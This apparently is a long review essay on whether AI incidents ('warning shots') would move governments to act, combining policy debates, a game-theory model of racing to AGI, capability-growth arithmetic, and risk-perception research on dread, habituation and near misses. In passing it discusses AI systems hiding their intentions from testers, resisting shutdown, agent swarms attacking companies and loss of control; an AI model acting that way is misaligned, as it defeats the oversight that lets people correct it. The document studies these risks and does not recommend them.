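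The test supports half of Barnett's conclusion. Governments evidently want to regulate AI for their own reasons, but those reasons shape the rules. The Chinese testing standard did not focus on catastrophes, and the commenter thought Biden's order would also have focused less on them without lobbying. China's government also wants to control what citizens read, a motive for regulating chatbots that would not help much against loss of control. The worry had reached China too. Another participant cited 2018 and 2019 white papers from Chinese standards bodies that mention AI systems threatening human safety and algorithms improving themselves.

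Barnett worried far more about bad rules than about no rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It banned people from breaking copy protection even when they were not infringing copyright, and some critics say it discouraged cryptography research around the world. Barnett feared that frightened legislators would do something similar with AI, acting quickly on a mistaken idea of the risk.

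Barnett and his critics disagreed in particular about whether governments would require tests that still work when an AI is hiding its intentions from the testers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him that governments would not adopt any such tests. Barnett expected researchers to demonstrate deception in experiments and regulators to adapt as the evidence grew. But regulators can't use a test that no one knows how to build, and a commenter replied that nobody yet had the tools to catch even the most obvious dangers from deception.

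People who agree about how governments behave can therefore still disagree about whether their response will be enough. Someone who thinks AI is fairly easy to control will see an order requiring companies to report their safety tests as a good start. Another of Barnett's commenters thought hardly anything short of stopping AI development would be enough, and found the same order only slightly encouraging.

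### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky doubted that people would ever agree that the time to act had come. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) draws on an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those in groups were much less likely to respond. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish rather than uncertainty about the fire.

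A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, as Yudkowsky points out in a passage that Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes. The bell creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Nobody loses face by walking out. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

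1. People will not act on an uncertain danger while they fear that others will think them foolish.
2. Only common knowledge that it is time to act removes the fear.
3. Leading scientists will not accept that AGI is near until they can see how to build it with their current tools, or their work stops feeling difficult, or an AI's intelligence astonishes them.
4. By then AGI will practically have arrived, so there will be no alarm while there is still time to leave the building.

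The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the essay's conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or not act. The essay predicts that those who wait for an alarm will, in the best case, start too late to help much and, in the average case, start only when it is essentially over.

Common knowledge can come from a public statement as well as from a single event. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because the list of names was public, both the signatories and people who had been too embarrassed to raise the subject could see who had signed.

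The embarrassment has faded further since then. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment, whose job is to make AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10 percent. Fortune (2026) called Coxon's message the first AI warning to go truly mainstream.

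Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about whether people would ever dare to talk about the danger. But a fire alarm also works because everyone has agreed beforehand what to do when it rings. Fortune followed Coxon's warning with the question of what to do about it, and there is no agreed answer. Some people want to halt AI development, some want to license it, and others want their own country to develop powerful AI first.

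### Leaders who fear for their own lives

Many people think that governments will do nothing about AI until it kills a lot of people, as they tightened security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The AI researcher David Krueger, a professor at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and the head of the nonprofit Evitable, rejected this in *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026). He thought that the comparison with earlier disasters left out what is special about AI:

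1. Politicians could usually afford to wait for a disaster before they dealt with a danger, because their own lives were not clearly at stake.
2. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including the politicians, and nothing guarantees a smaller one first.
3. Leaders who understand this will take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.
4. Governments can therefore act without a catastrophe to push them.

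On this view, most people have not been paying attention to AI or have not understood the situation, rather than being callous or stupid about it. Minor incidents or public statements can correct either problem. Krueger had watched concern grow for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. He also found it grim that some people hope for a deadly warning shot, because those people would have to tell the survivors that they had thought them too stupid to learn any other way.

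Krueger's best example is the atomic bomb. Governments understood its power before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only on the details. This supports his claim about alarm, but it is much less encouraging about action, because a leader who fears for his life may decide that the safest course is to own the weapon. American leaders who feared the bomb tried to build it before Germany did. After the war, the two governments never settled details such as inspections and who would disarm first, and each built thousands of warheads.

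A commenter objected to Krueger's third premise, arguing that most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens. The commenter added that people find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from abstract predictions. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* gives an example. Its writer worked in AI safety and had already estimated the risk, but felt the danger only after the Hugging Face attack. If an abstract probability left such a person calm, it will probably not alarm a busy president.

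That attack killed no one, so it also supports the view of Krueger, who had named it among the lesser incidents that might be enough. The commenter did not think people need a real disaster either, and suggested that vivid scenarios, films or even a video game might produce the same feeling. The attack moved one safety researcher, but *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* reports that society is still mostly not waking up to the risk.

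### Wake-up calls that people sleep through

People who make politically impossible proposals about AI often promise that some shock will soon make them possible. Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, warned them not to count on it. For their plan to work, all of the following have to be true:

1. A shock comes before the worst harm does.
2. People recognize that AI caused it.
3. It draws attention to the dangers that matter most.

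Leicht thought that each of these could easily fail, and concluded that nobody should rest a policy on them.

A useful shock may not come, partly because safeguards work. As developers get better at preventing misuse, amateurs fail and small incidents disappear. The first people to do serious harm may then be those with enough skill and money to get past every barrier, and the harm may be correspondingly large. Near misses will not provide a useful shock either, because few of them reach the national news. Leicht's examples include an AI agent that orders dangerous pathogens from sellers who become suspicious at the last moment.

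AI's effects on employment lag behind its abilities and arrive too gradually to shock anyone. Consulting and software firms hire slightly fewer graduates each year, and online freelance work declines a little, but no single month's change is big enough to make headlines. By the time enough people have lost out to form a political force, the losses that an early policy should have prevented have already happened.

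People may not recognize a large AI disaster as one. After a cyberattack, they would first have to deal with dead screens and failing power grids. Skilled criminals could have done the same without AI, and investigators may take months to discover how the attackers became so capable. By then, officials may have ordered better firewalls and done nothing about the AI models. An engineered pathogen would raise the same difficulty, because it would spread much faster than investigators could trace its origin. Serious discussion of whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory began only years after the outbreak, too late to shape the response. Leicht finds the evidence for an escape compelling, but many scientists do not. Nate Soares of MIRI also saw the pandemic as a reason for pessimism in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), because US agencies kept funding risky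 virus research after it.

The shock might also concern a minor problem. A deepfake of a senior official could cause a stock market panic, and legislators would then focus on deepfakes. Krueger hopes that job losses will create the will to stop AI. Leicht replies that when unemployment rises, politicians call in unions and employers, who have their own aims and may regard people in AI policy as part of the problem. He also suspects that the first shock will matter most, because by the time of later ones legislators will have written laws and people will have taken sides. Preparing for a repeat of one shock can leave a country exposed to a different one. France spent the 1930s fortifying its border against an infantry assault like those of the First World War, and in 1940 German tanks went around the fortifications.

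Some AI harms are harder to recognize than others. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could read logs of what the agents had done. But a criminal who runs a stolen or freely downloadable model on his own computers will not hand over logs. Leicht proposes investing in tracing harms to AI quickly, while people are still paying attention, and making allies of unions and others before a crisis brings them to power. His claim about the first shock is the weakest part of the argument. He supports it mainly with the story of the French fortifications, and he admits that later shocks would still change some minds.

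*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that preparation may matter more than the size of the shock, based on its author's own reaction to ChatGPT. The author describes having spent years working out what each new AI capability would mean for safety, and so seeing the implications of ChatGPT at once. It also argues that several other warning shots failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening at the time.

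### Too many signals at once

Another worry is that advances in AI now come so often that no single one stands out. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against a Go champion that no expert had expected. In 2022, ChatGPT let millions of people talk to a language model. Both were obviously new. Developers now release better systems every few weeks, so people who only read the headlines see steady progress and can miss how much the systems have improved overall.

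The risks have also multiplied. When the campaign group PauseAI marched in London in early 2026, the protesters' concerns ranged from human extinction to the future of human creativity. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear surveillance or engineered pathogens are watching for different warning shots. They also get their news from separate feeds, where others may have dismissed or reinterpreted an incident before they hear of it. If each signal reaches only part of the public and is soon out of date, incidents can accumulate without any of them prompting action.

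Americans had been vaguely aware of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and of a Soviet long-range missile test in August 1957, but neither had made much impression. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik that October made a much stronger one, because it bore on the one fear that most Americans shared, a nuclear attack. Within a year Congress passed a major education law, and by 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.

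But many weak signals can also add up. The growth in concern that Krueger describes happened without any single catastrophe, and people with different fears can want the same thing. A translator losing work and a researcher who expects extinction might both vote to slow AI down. Agreeing on a specific measure is harder. If 60 percent of voters are alarmed but divide equally among six demands, each demand has only 10 percent support, which is why Leicht wants the coalition in place early.

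A clear signal could also speed up AI development instead of prompting caution. The United States responded to Sputnik by speeding up its own space program, and an AI incident that shows how powerful the technology is could similarly persuade governments to invest more in it.

### When the cost of disaster cancels out

The economist David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, used a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot would do little to slow a race between rivals. Two players, such as the United States and China, are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D, whoever caused it. The player who deploys first pays an investment cost I, and the other gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. Their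 expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. If we subtract the follower's payoff from the leader's, it disappears:

Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The advantage of going first does not depend on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10, the follower gets nothing, and the AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe. A warning shot then convinces both players that a disaster would be ten times as bad as they had thought.

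| Expected payoff to one player | Before (D = 200) | After (D = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −30 | −750 |
| Its rival deploys first | −80 | −800 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is 50 points better than following, both before and after the warning shot. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of cases in which a player deploys to beat its rival even though it expects to lose by deploying. In this example, the region covers prizes worth between about 17 and 150. After the warning shot, the upper limit rises to 1,350, so more races end in a deployment that both players expect to regret.

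A warning shot can even speed things up if each player trusts its own AGI more than its rival's, because the players most afraid of a disaster then have the most reason to hurry. If each player thinks that its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, each believes that going first also reduces the risk of disaster. This adds a tenth of D to the advantage of going first, which is therefore 70 before the warning shot and 250 after it.

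Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. Waiting is therefore much better than a failed attack, and the prospect of a more destructive war gives everyone more reason to wait. In the AI race he describes, waiting offers no protection, because a rival's mistake would also kill the side that waited.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion needs several assumptions. The most important is that the rival will deploy if you do not, which is why Tan's comparison leaves out the bottom row of the table. If each player could trust the other to hold off, both would get 0, which is better than −30 and far better than −750, so a warning shot would make restraint more attractive. Tan acknowledges a similar 2025 result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in whose model mutual restraint is stable once the expected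 harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Their players have not yet started to race, whereas Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. In practice, then, a frightened government would have to convince another that it will stop, and inspections would help with that more than fear would.

The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower got 40 percent of the prize, the advantage of going first would drop from 50 to 2. Tan therefore suggests treaties under which the winner shares its gains.

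Tan also assumes that a disaster hurts both players equally. That is true of extinction, but a limited accident is usually worse for the company that caused it, which may face lawsuits, lose customers and draw regulators' attention. Any cost that falls only on the leader still reduces its advantage from deploying. In the example, a penalty of 125 for deploying an unsafe AGI would remove the whole advantage, since the leader would have a 40 percent chance of paying it. Tan wants developers to put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To make them as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires, the penalty would have to be twice D. Nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, as he concedes, but a smaller sum would still help.

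Finally, Tan considers warning shots that make people think a disaster would be worse. An incident could also persuade them that AI is harder to control, which lowers π, the chance that AGI is safe. This changes the result because the chance of winning anything also depends on π, so it does not cancel out. If the players' estimate of π fell from 60 to 20 percent, the advantage of going first would shrink from 50 to 10, and below 10 percent there would be no advantage. But a very large prize, V, weakens this effect. If V were 10,000, the players would keep racing until they thought the chance of a safe AGI was below one in a thousand.

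Tan grants that a warning shot would matter if it were severe enough to make governments impose liability or share the prize. His result assumes two rivals with no authority above them, so it does not apply to two companies in the same country, whose government can stop both at once.

### How much AI can change during the response

A strong, well-aimed response can still come too late. If a capability doubles at a constant rate, the number of doublings during the response lag is the lag divided by the doubling time. With a lag of 24 months and a doubling time of 4 months, the capability doubles six times, growing 64-fold. With a doubling time of 7 months, it grows about 11-fold.

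| Response lag | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 60 months | 32,768-fold | 380-fold |

These doubling times are realistic for at least one measure. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. Bregman finds METR's graph scarier than the carbon dioxide graph that Al Gore used to show. If a warning shot involved AI that could handle one-hour tasks, and the resulting rules took effect 24 months later, they would apply to AI that could handle tasks of about 11 hours at the slower rate, or 64 hours at the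 faster one.

The lag could be longer than 24 months. One of Barnett's commenters pointed to tobacco and asbestos, whose makers held off serious regulation for decades. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also describes American, British and European politicians who have delayed or weakened AI rules even though most of the public wants them.

The table leaves out how close to danger AI was when the warning came. A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks does not make AI 64 times as dangerous, and a measure is in time only if it takes effect before AI reaches a dangerous level. Suppose a warning shot happens when AI has a tenth of the capability it would need to cause a catastrophe. That leaves 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower, so a response that takes 24 months is too late at either rate. If the warning comes at a hundredth of the dangerous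 level, 27 or 47 months remain, and the same response is in time. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so we cannot tell which case applies.

The growth rate could also rise if AI systems take over more of AI research, or fall if developers run short of chips or electricity. The calculation assumes that the response has no effect until the last day of the lag. In practice, companies may pause a project and governments may restrict chip sales while legislators are still arguing, and these early measures would slow growth. During the pandemic, Americans stayed at home before anyone ordered them to. But people could protect themselves from the virus by staying in, and households have no similar precaution against loss of control.

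The type of rule also matters. A ban on one kind of faulty behavior may be obsolete by the time it takes effect, while a licensing requirement for any system above a certain size would also cover systems built later.

Governments can also shorten the lag by preparing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) propose building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development everywhere if governments choose to. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who expects regulation by default.) The switch would include ways to monitor the specialized chips that advanced AI needs and a plan for emergencies. Barnett and Scher believe that AI will probably cause human extinction unless people change course, but they argue that the switch should appeal even to those who disagree, because it would also help against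 terrorism and war. If it cut the response lag from 24 months to 6, AI on the faster trend would grow less than threefold before the response took effect, instead of 64-fold. But governments would have to start building the switch before they are alarmed enough to want to use it.

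## Experiments and field studies on alarm and habituation

Laws take months or years to pass, so how long alarm lasts matters as well as how strong it is. Most of the research is about hurricanes, spacecraft and the weather rather than AI, but it gives some idea of when people become frightened of a danger and when they get used to it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied why people fear some technologies far more than the number of deaths seems to justify. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon. The participants judged the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles and nuclear power. They also rated each on nine characteristics, such as how new it was, whether people chose to run the risk, and whether they could think about it calmly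 or dreaded it.

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarizes later work with up to 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, most of which fell into two groups, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scored high on dread if people saw it as uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. It scored high on unfamiliarity if it was new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Dread mattered more, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of risk experts, who mostly went by expected deaths, ranked it 20th.

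Slovic also argued that the public reacts to what an accident seems to reveal about the future. A train crash can kill many people and cause little concern beyond their families, because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power. Schubert similarly said that people would not forget a rogue AI as quickly as an oil spill.

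These studies can't show whether dread makes people think a hazard is risky or the other way round. They also mostly compare average ratings of different hazards, which exaggerates how well dread predicts any one person's opinion.

Loss of control over AI would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, but unfamiliarity wears off. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Using generative AI did not make participants feel more at risk, and it gave them a better opinion of the technology. But it also made them more supportive of progressive social policy, so people can want more protection without being more afraid. The study was about automation, though, and someone who likes using a chatbot might still be horrified by an AI that resists being switched off.

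### Slow trends and sudden breaks

People may overlook a slowly growing danger, but graphing the same trend differently can make it more noticeable. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about Townsville, a fictional town where residents skate on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen completely each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

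People who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. Those who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had changed more than the other group did, although they hadn't seen any temperatures.

A further experiment with 398 people suggested a reason. Of those who saw the lake record, 73 percent thought the pattern broke at some point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both kinds of data with a constant rate of change, so neither contained a break. People who thought they saw one also rated the impact of climate change higher.

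Careful statistical reasoning can produce the same illusion. Liu and colleagues built a model that calculates how likely it is that the pattern changed in a given year *i*:

P(change at i | data) ∝ P(change at i) × P(data up to i | θ₁) × P(data after i | θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ describe the pattern before and after the change, such as the lake's chance of freezing. The model gives a year a high probability of being the point of change if one pattern fits the data before it well and another fits the data after it. When the researchers gave it gradually changing data, the probability was concentrated more sharply on particular years for the lake records than for the temperatures. Slow warming is easily mistaken for ordinary variation between winters, while a lake that nearly always froze and now rarely does seems to have changed suddenly.

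*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports an effect that held up in several repeat experiments and with real lake and temperature records. But the effect was less than one point on a ten-point scale, and people gave their ratings just after looking at a graph. The main experiment did not ask whether they would pay higher taxes to address climate change.

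An index of AI capability that rises by a few points every few months resembles the temperature graph, while a list of the years in which an AI system broke into an outside company's computers resembles the lake record. Barnett's premise that people will notice AI's gradual progress is therefore more plausible if somebody presents it as milestones that AI has either passed or not, although each milestone is news only once.

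### How fast the unusual becomes ordinary

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people stop remarking on unusual weather. The researchers counted the tweets about weather among 2.18 billion from 12.8 million users in the continental United States, posted between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week of the year, they compared temperatures with the 1981 to 1990 average. Temperatures had since changed much more in some places than in others, so the researchers could compare people who were new to an unusual temperature with people who had experienced it for years.

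When a week was 3°C colder than the old average, people at first commented on the weather more than usual. After a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on it. Comments on hot, humid weather seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

But extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years. The researchers measured this by scoring tweets that did not mention the weather. So people may stop talking about a problem without having solved it or learned to live with it comfortably.

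From these results, Moore and colleagues worked out what people treat as normal. It is a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years earlier:

normal = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

T₂ is the temperature two years ago, and so on, and the weights w add up to 1. The weights are largest for two to four years ago. Suppose the average memory is four years old and the climate warms by a steady 0.05°C a year. Then the weather will always feel 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years, when it is 4°C warmer than at the start. When Moore and colleagues applied their formula to projections for a high-emissions future, 26 percent of the years in this century were cooler than people would expect.

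By the same arithmetic, if people compare today's AI with what they remember from a year ago, a capability that doubles every seven months will always seem 3.3 times as great, and one that doubles every four months will seem 8 times as great. Fast progress therefore makes a stronger impression than slow progress, but the impression grows only if progress speeds up. This assumes that people judge AI as they judge the weather, which may not be true.

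Moore and colleagues warn that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to than unusual temperatures. They also measured conversation, which is quite different from political pressure. In a preliminary check, they found that county-level belief in climate change was related to recent temperatures, even after they accounted for long-term warming, but they call for more work on that connection.

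The economist Justin Gallagher (2014) found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* that purchases of flood insurance in American communities jump in the year after a flood, then steadily fall back to their old level. In communities that escaped the flood but were in the same television market, purchases rose about a third as much. People who only see an AI incident on the news may also react less than its victims, and only temporarily.

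### Near misses that reassure

People can be reassured by events that should worry them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission, in different versions of the story, succeeded, failed, or avoided failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much more highly than the one who failed.

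In later experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They seemed to feel safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

Some reassurance would be reasonable, since every success is evidence of safety, but a near miss is also evidence of danger. An invented example shows how much this can matter. An engineer thinks a new spacecraft is equally likely to have a sound design or a bad one.

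| Result of a flight | If the design is sound | If the design is bad |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 97% | 50% |
| Damage, but a safe return | 2% | 30% |
| Loss of the spacecraft | 1% | 20% |

Before the first flight, she should put the chance of losing the spacecraft at 10.5 percent. If it returns undamaged, she should lower her estimate for the next flight to about 7.5 percent. If it returns safely but damaged, she should raise it to about 19 percent, because damage is 15 times as likely with a bad design as with a sound one. But if she records the damaged flight only as a success, she will lower her estimate to 9.5 percent, half what it should be.

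*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examined the same mistake in decisions about flood insurance and evacuation. Both professional risk experts and members of the general public took fewer precautions if they had been lucky before (OHS Online, *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, 2011).

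Near misses can also make people more careful. The driver who nods off may decide to stop driving tired instead of concluding that he can get away with it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared these two reactions in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using scenarios in which a storm threatened a household, a cruise or an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more care.

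The researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a review for safety professionals, notes that the same event can be either, depending on how people look at it. It also concludes that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming. If so, a near miss will usually frighten people only after someone explains how close it came to disaster.

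Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, in which a bad decision causes no real flood damage. Real storms also leave reminders, such as fallen trees and damaged roofs, that might push people toward the more worried view.

### Normalization of deviance at NASA

An organization can make the same mistake, even when it records every sign of danger. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

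The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and concluded instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that NASA had largely followed its procedures, but that those procedures had gradually come to allow hot gas to damage the seals, which the original design did not allow at all. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. They studied it, decided that the seal had enough margin, and kept flying.

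Similar damage on later flights then seemed normal. When worse damage appeared, engineers studied that too and accepted it. Vaughan describes a sequence that NASA repeated over several years. Engineers found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made it easier to accept the risk the next time.

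The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which did not clearly link cold to damage, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. After years of accepting damage, the engineers had to show that this launch was more dangerous than the earlier ones.

Unlike Moore's Twitter users, who stopped commenting on the weather, NASA's engineers kept writing reports about the seals. A law requiring AI companies to report dangerous behavior would therefore not prevent normalization by itself. Company staff and regulators could file the reports, explain each one and approve the next system. A developer that loosens its safety rules after several uneventful releases may be normalizing danger in the same way, but it may also be responding to competition or better evidence of safety.

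Hospital staff can also come to accept even flagrant violations of safety standards for years, as Banja (2010) explains in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*. *Disaster Incubation* (ccrm90) compares Vaughan's idea with "drift", in which groups adopt shortcuts that work well for them but conflict with the wider organization's rules. But Vaughan studied *Challenger* because it ended in disaster. To find out how dangerous normalization usually is, we would also need to count the organizations that relaxed a rule and were right to do so.

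Leaders may be able to counteract habituation. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because leaders may emphasize safety when everyone is already being careful, such as just after an accident.

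### What messages about AI do to beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on what people believe after reading about AI disasters. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the results.

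The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms, although critics had often said that talking about extinction would.

All groups still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the existential harm was human extinction. This suggests that the participants did not fully grasp what extinction would mean, or that a ten-point scale cannot capture how severe it would be.

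Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up, so the effect might have disappeared within a week. They also measured support for AI policies in one experiment but do not report the result in the main article. We know that a few headlines can slightly change people's beliefs about AI, but not whether this makes them want anything done.

A longer and livelier presentation may have a larger effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. In each survey, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction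 or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

The average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (61 percent) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
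|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The people who had heard the most about AI risk reacted the least, probably because they had already heard most of the arguments. Habituation would mean that they had come to fear the danger less, but they had not started out calmer, since familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event. People can also stop reacting to new warnings because earlier ones convinced them.

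The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of its authors. The second survey came at the end of the evening, so it didn't measure what the audience thought a month later.

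Comparison groups can deal with some of these problems. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on cuts to American science funding, some participants used an AI for about six minutes to write a personalized story in which the cuts delayed their own medical care. One comparison group read a moving story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and another did a similar writing exercise with no policy content. A study of AI incidents could use the same design to separate the effect of the incident from that of reading any emotional story.

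In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that warning of extinction is the right way to get people to act. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the harm could affect people's own lives, such as job loss or damage to mental health. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, so they have an interest in which messages work. If the paper is right, the public could become alarmed about AI and still demand measures that do little about loss of control.

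### What officials and legislators do

In late 2021, two researchers at Purdue University tested how different messages about AI affected the behavior of US state legislators. Their article, LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that stories mattered as much as expert information. This fits the objection to Krueger that abstract arguments rarely move people, though expert information did no worse than stories. The study took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when most legislators had thought little about AI.

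ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers the group met supported its campaign publicly. The campaign described AI as an extinction risk and called for regulation of the most powerful systems. People had told the group beforehand that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

As ControlAI points out, a public signature is better evidence than a polite reaction in a meeting. But lawmakers who agree to meet a campaign group may already be sympathetic, and ControlAI did not compare them with similar lawmakers it had not met. Signing a statement is also much easier than voting for a law that a large industry opposes. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the group says that more British parliamentarians are now speaking openly about superintelligence, and hopes that each one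 makes it easier for the next to do so. Speaking openly in this way builds the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought was missing.

Others show officials the danger instead of describing it. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, the nonprofit CivAI has demonstrated AI's dangers to federal standards staff, police officials and a group of state lawmakers from across the country. An Arizona official then used CivAI's training tool with election officials in the state's 15 counties, which suggests he found it useful. But to learn whether it changes policy, researchers would have to show it to randomly chosen officials and compare their later votes or budgets with those of officials who hadn't seen it.

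### A run of similar AI incidents

Suppose AI agents break into a company every few months, and each time engineers stop them before they do much harm. On Slovic's account, the first break-in should greatly alarm people, because it is unfamiliar and suggests that worse may follow. Later ones will seem more ordinary. The near-miss experiments suggest that each successful defense will also reassure people, especially those who run the systems, unless someone shows them how close the break-in came to causing a disaster.

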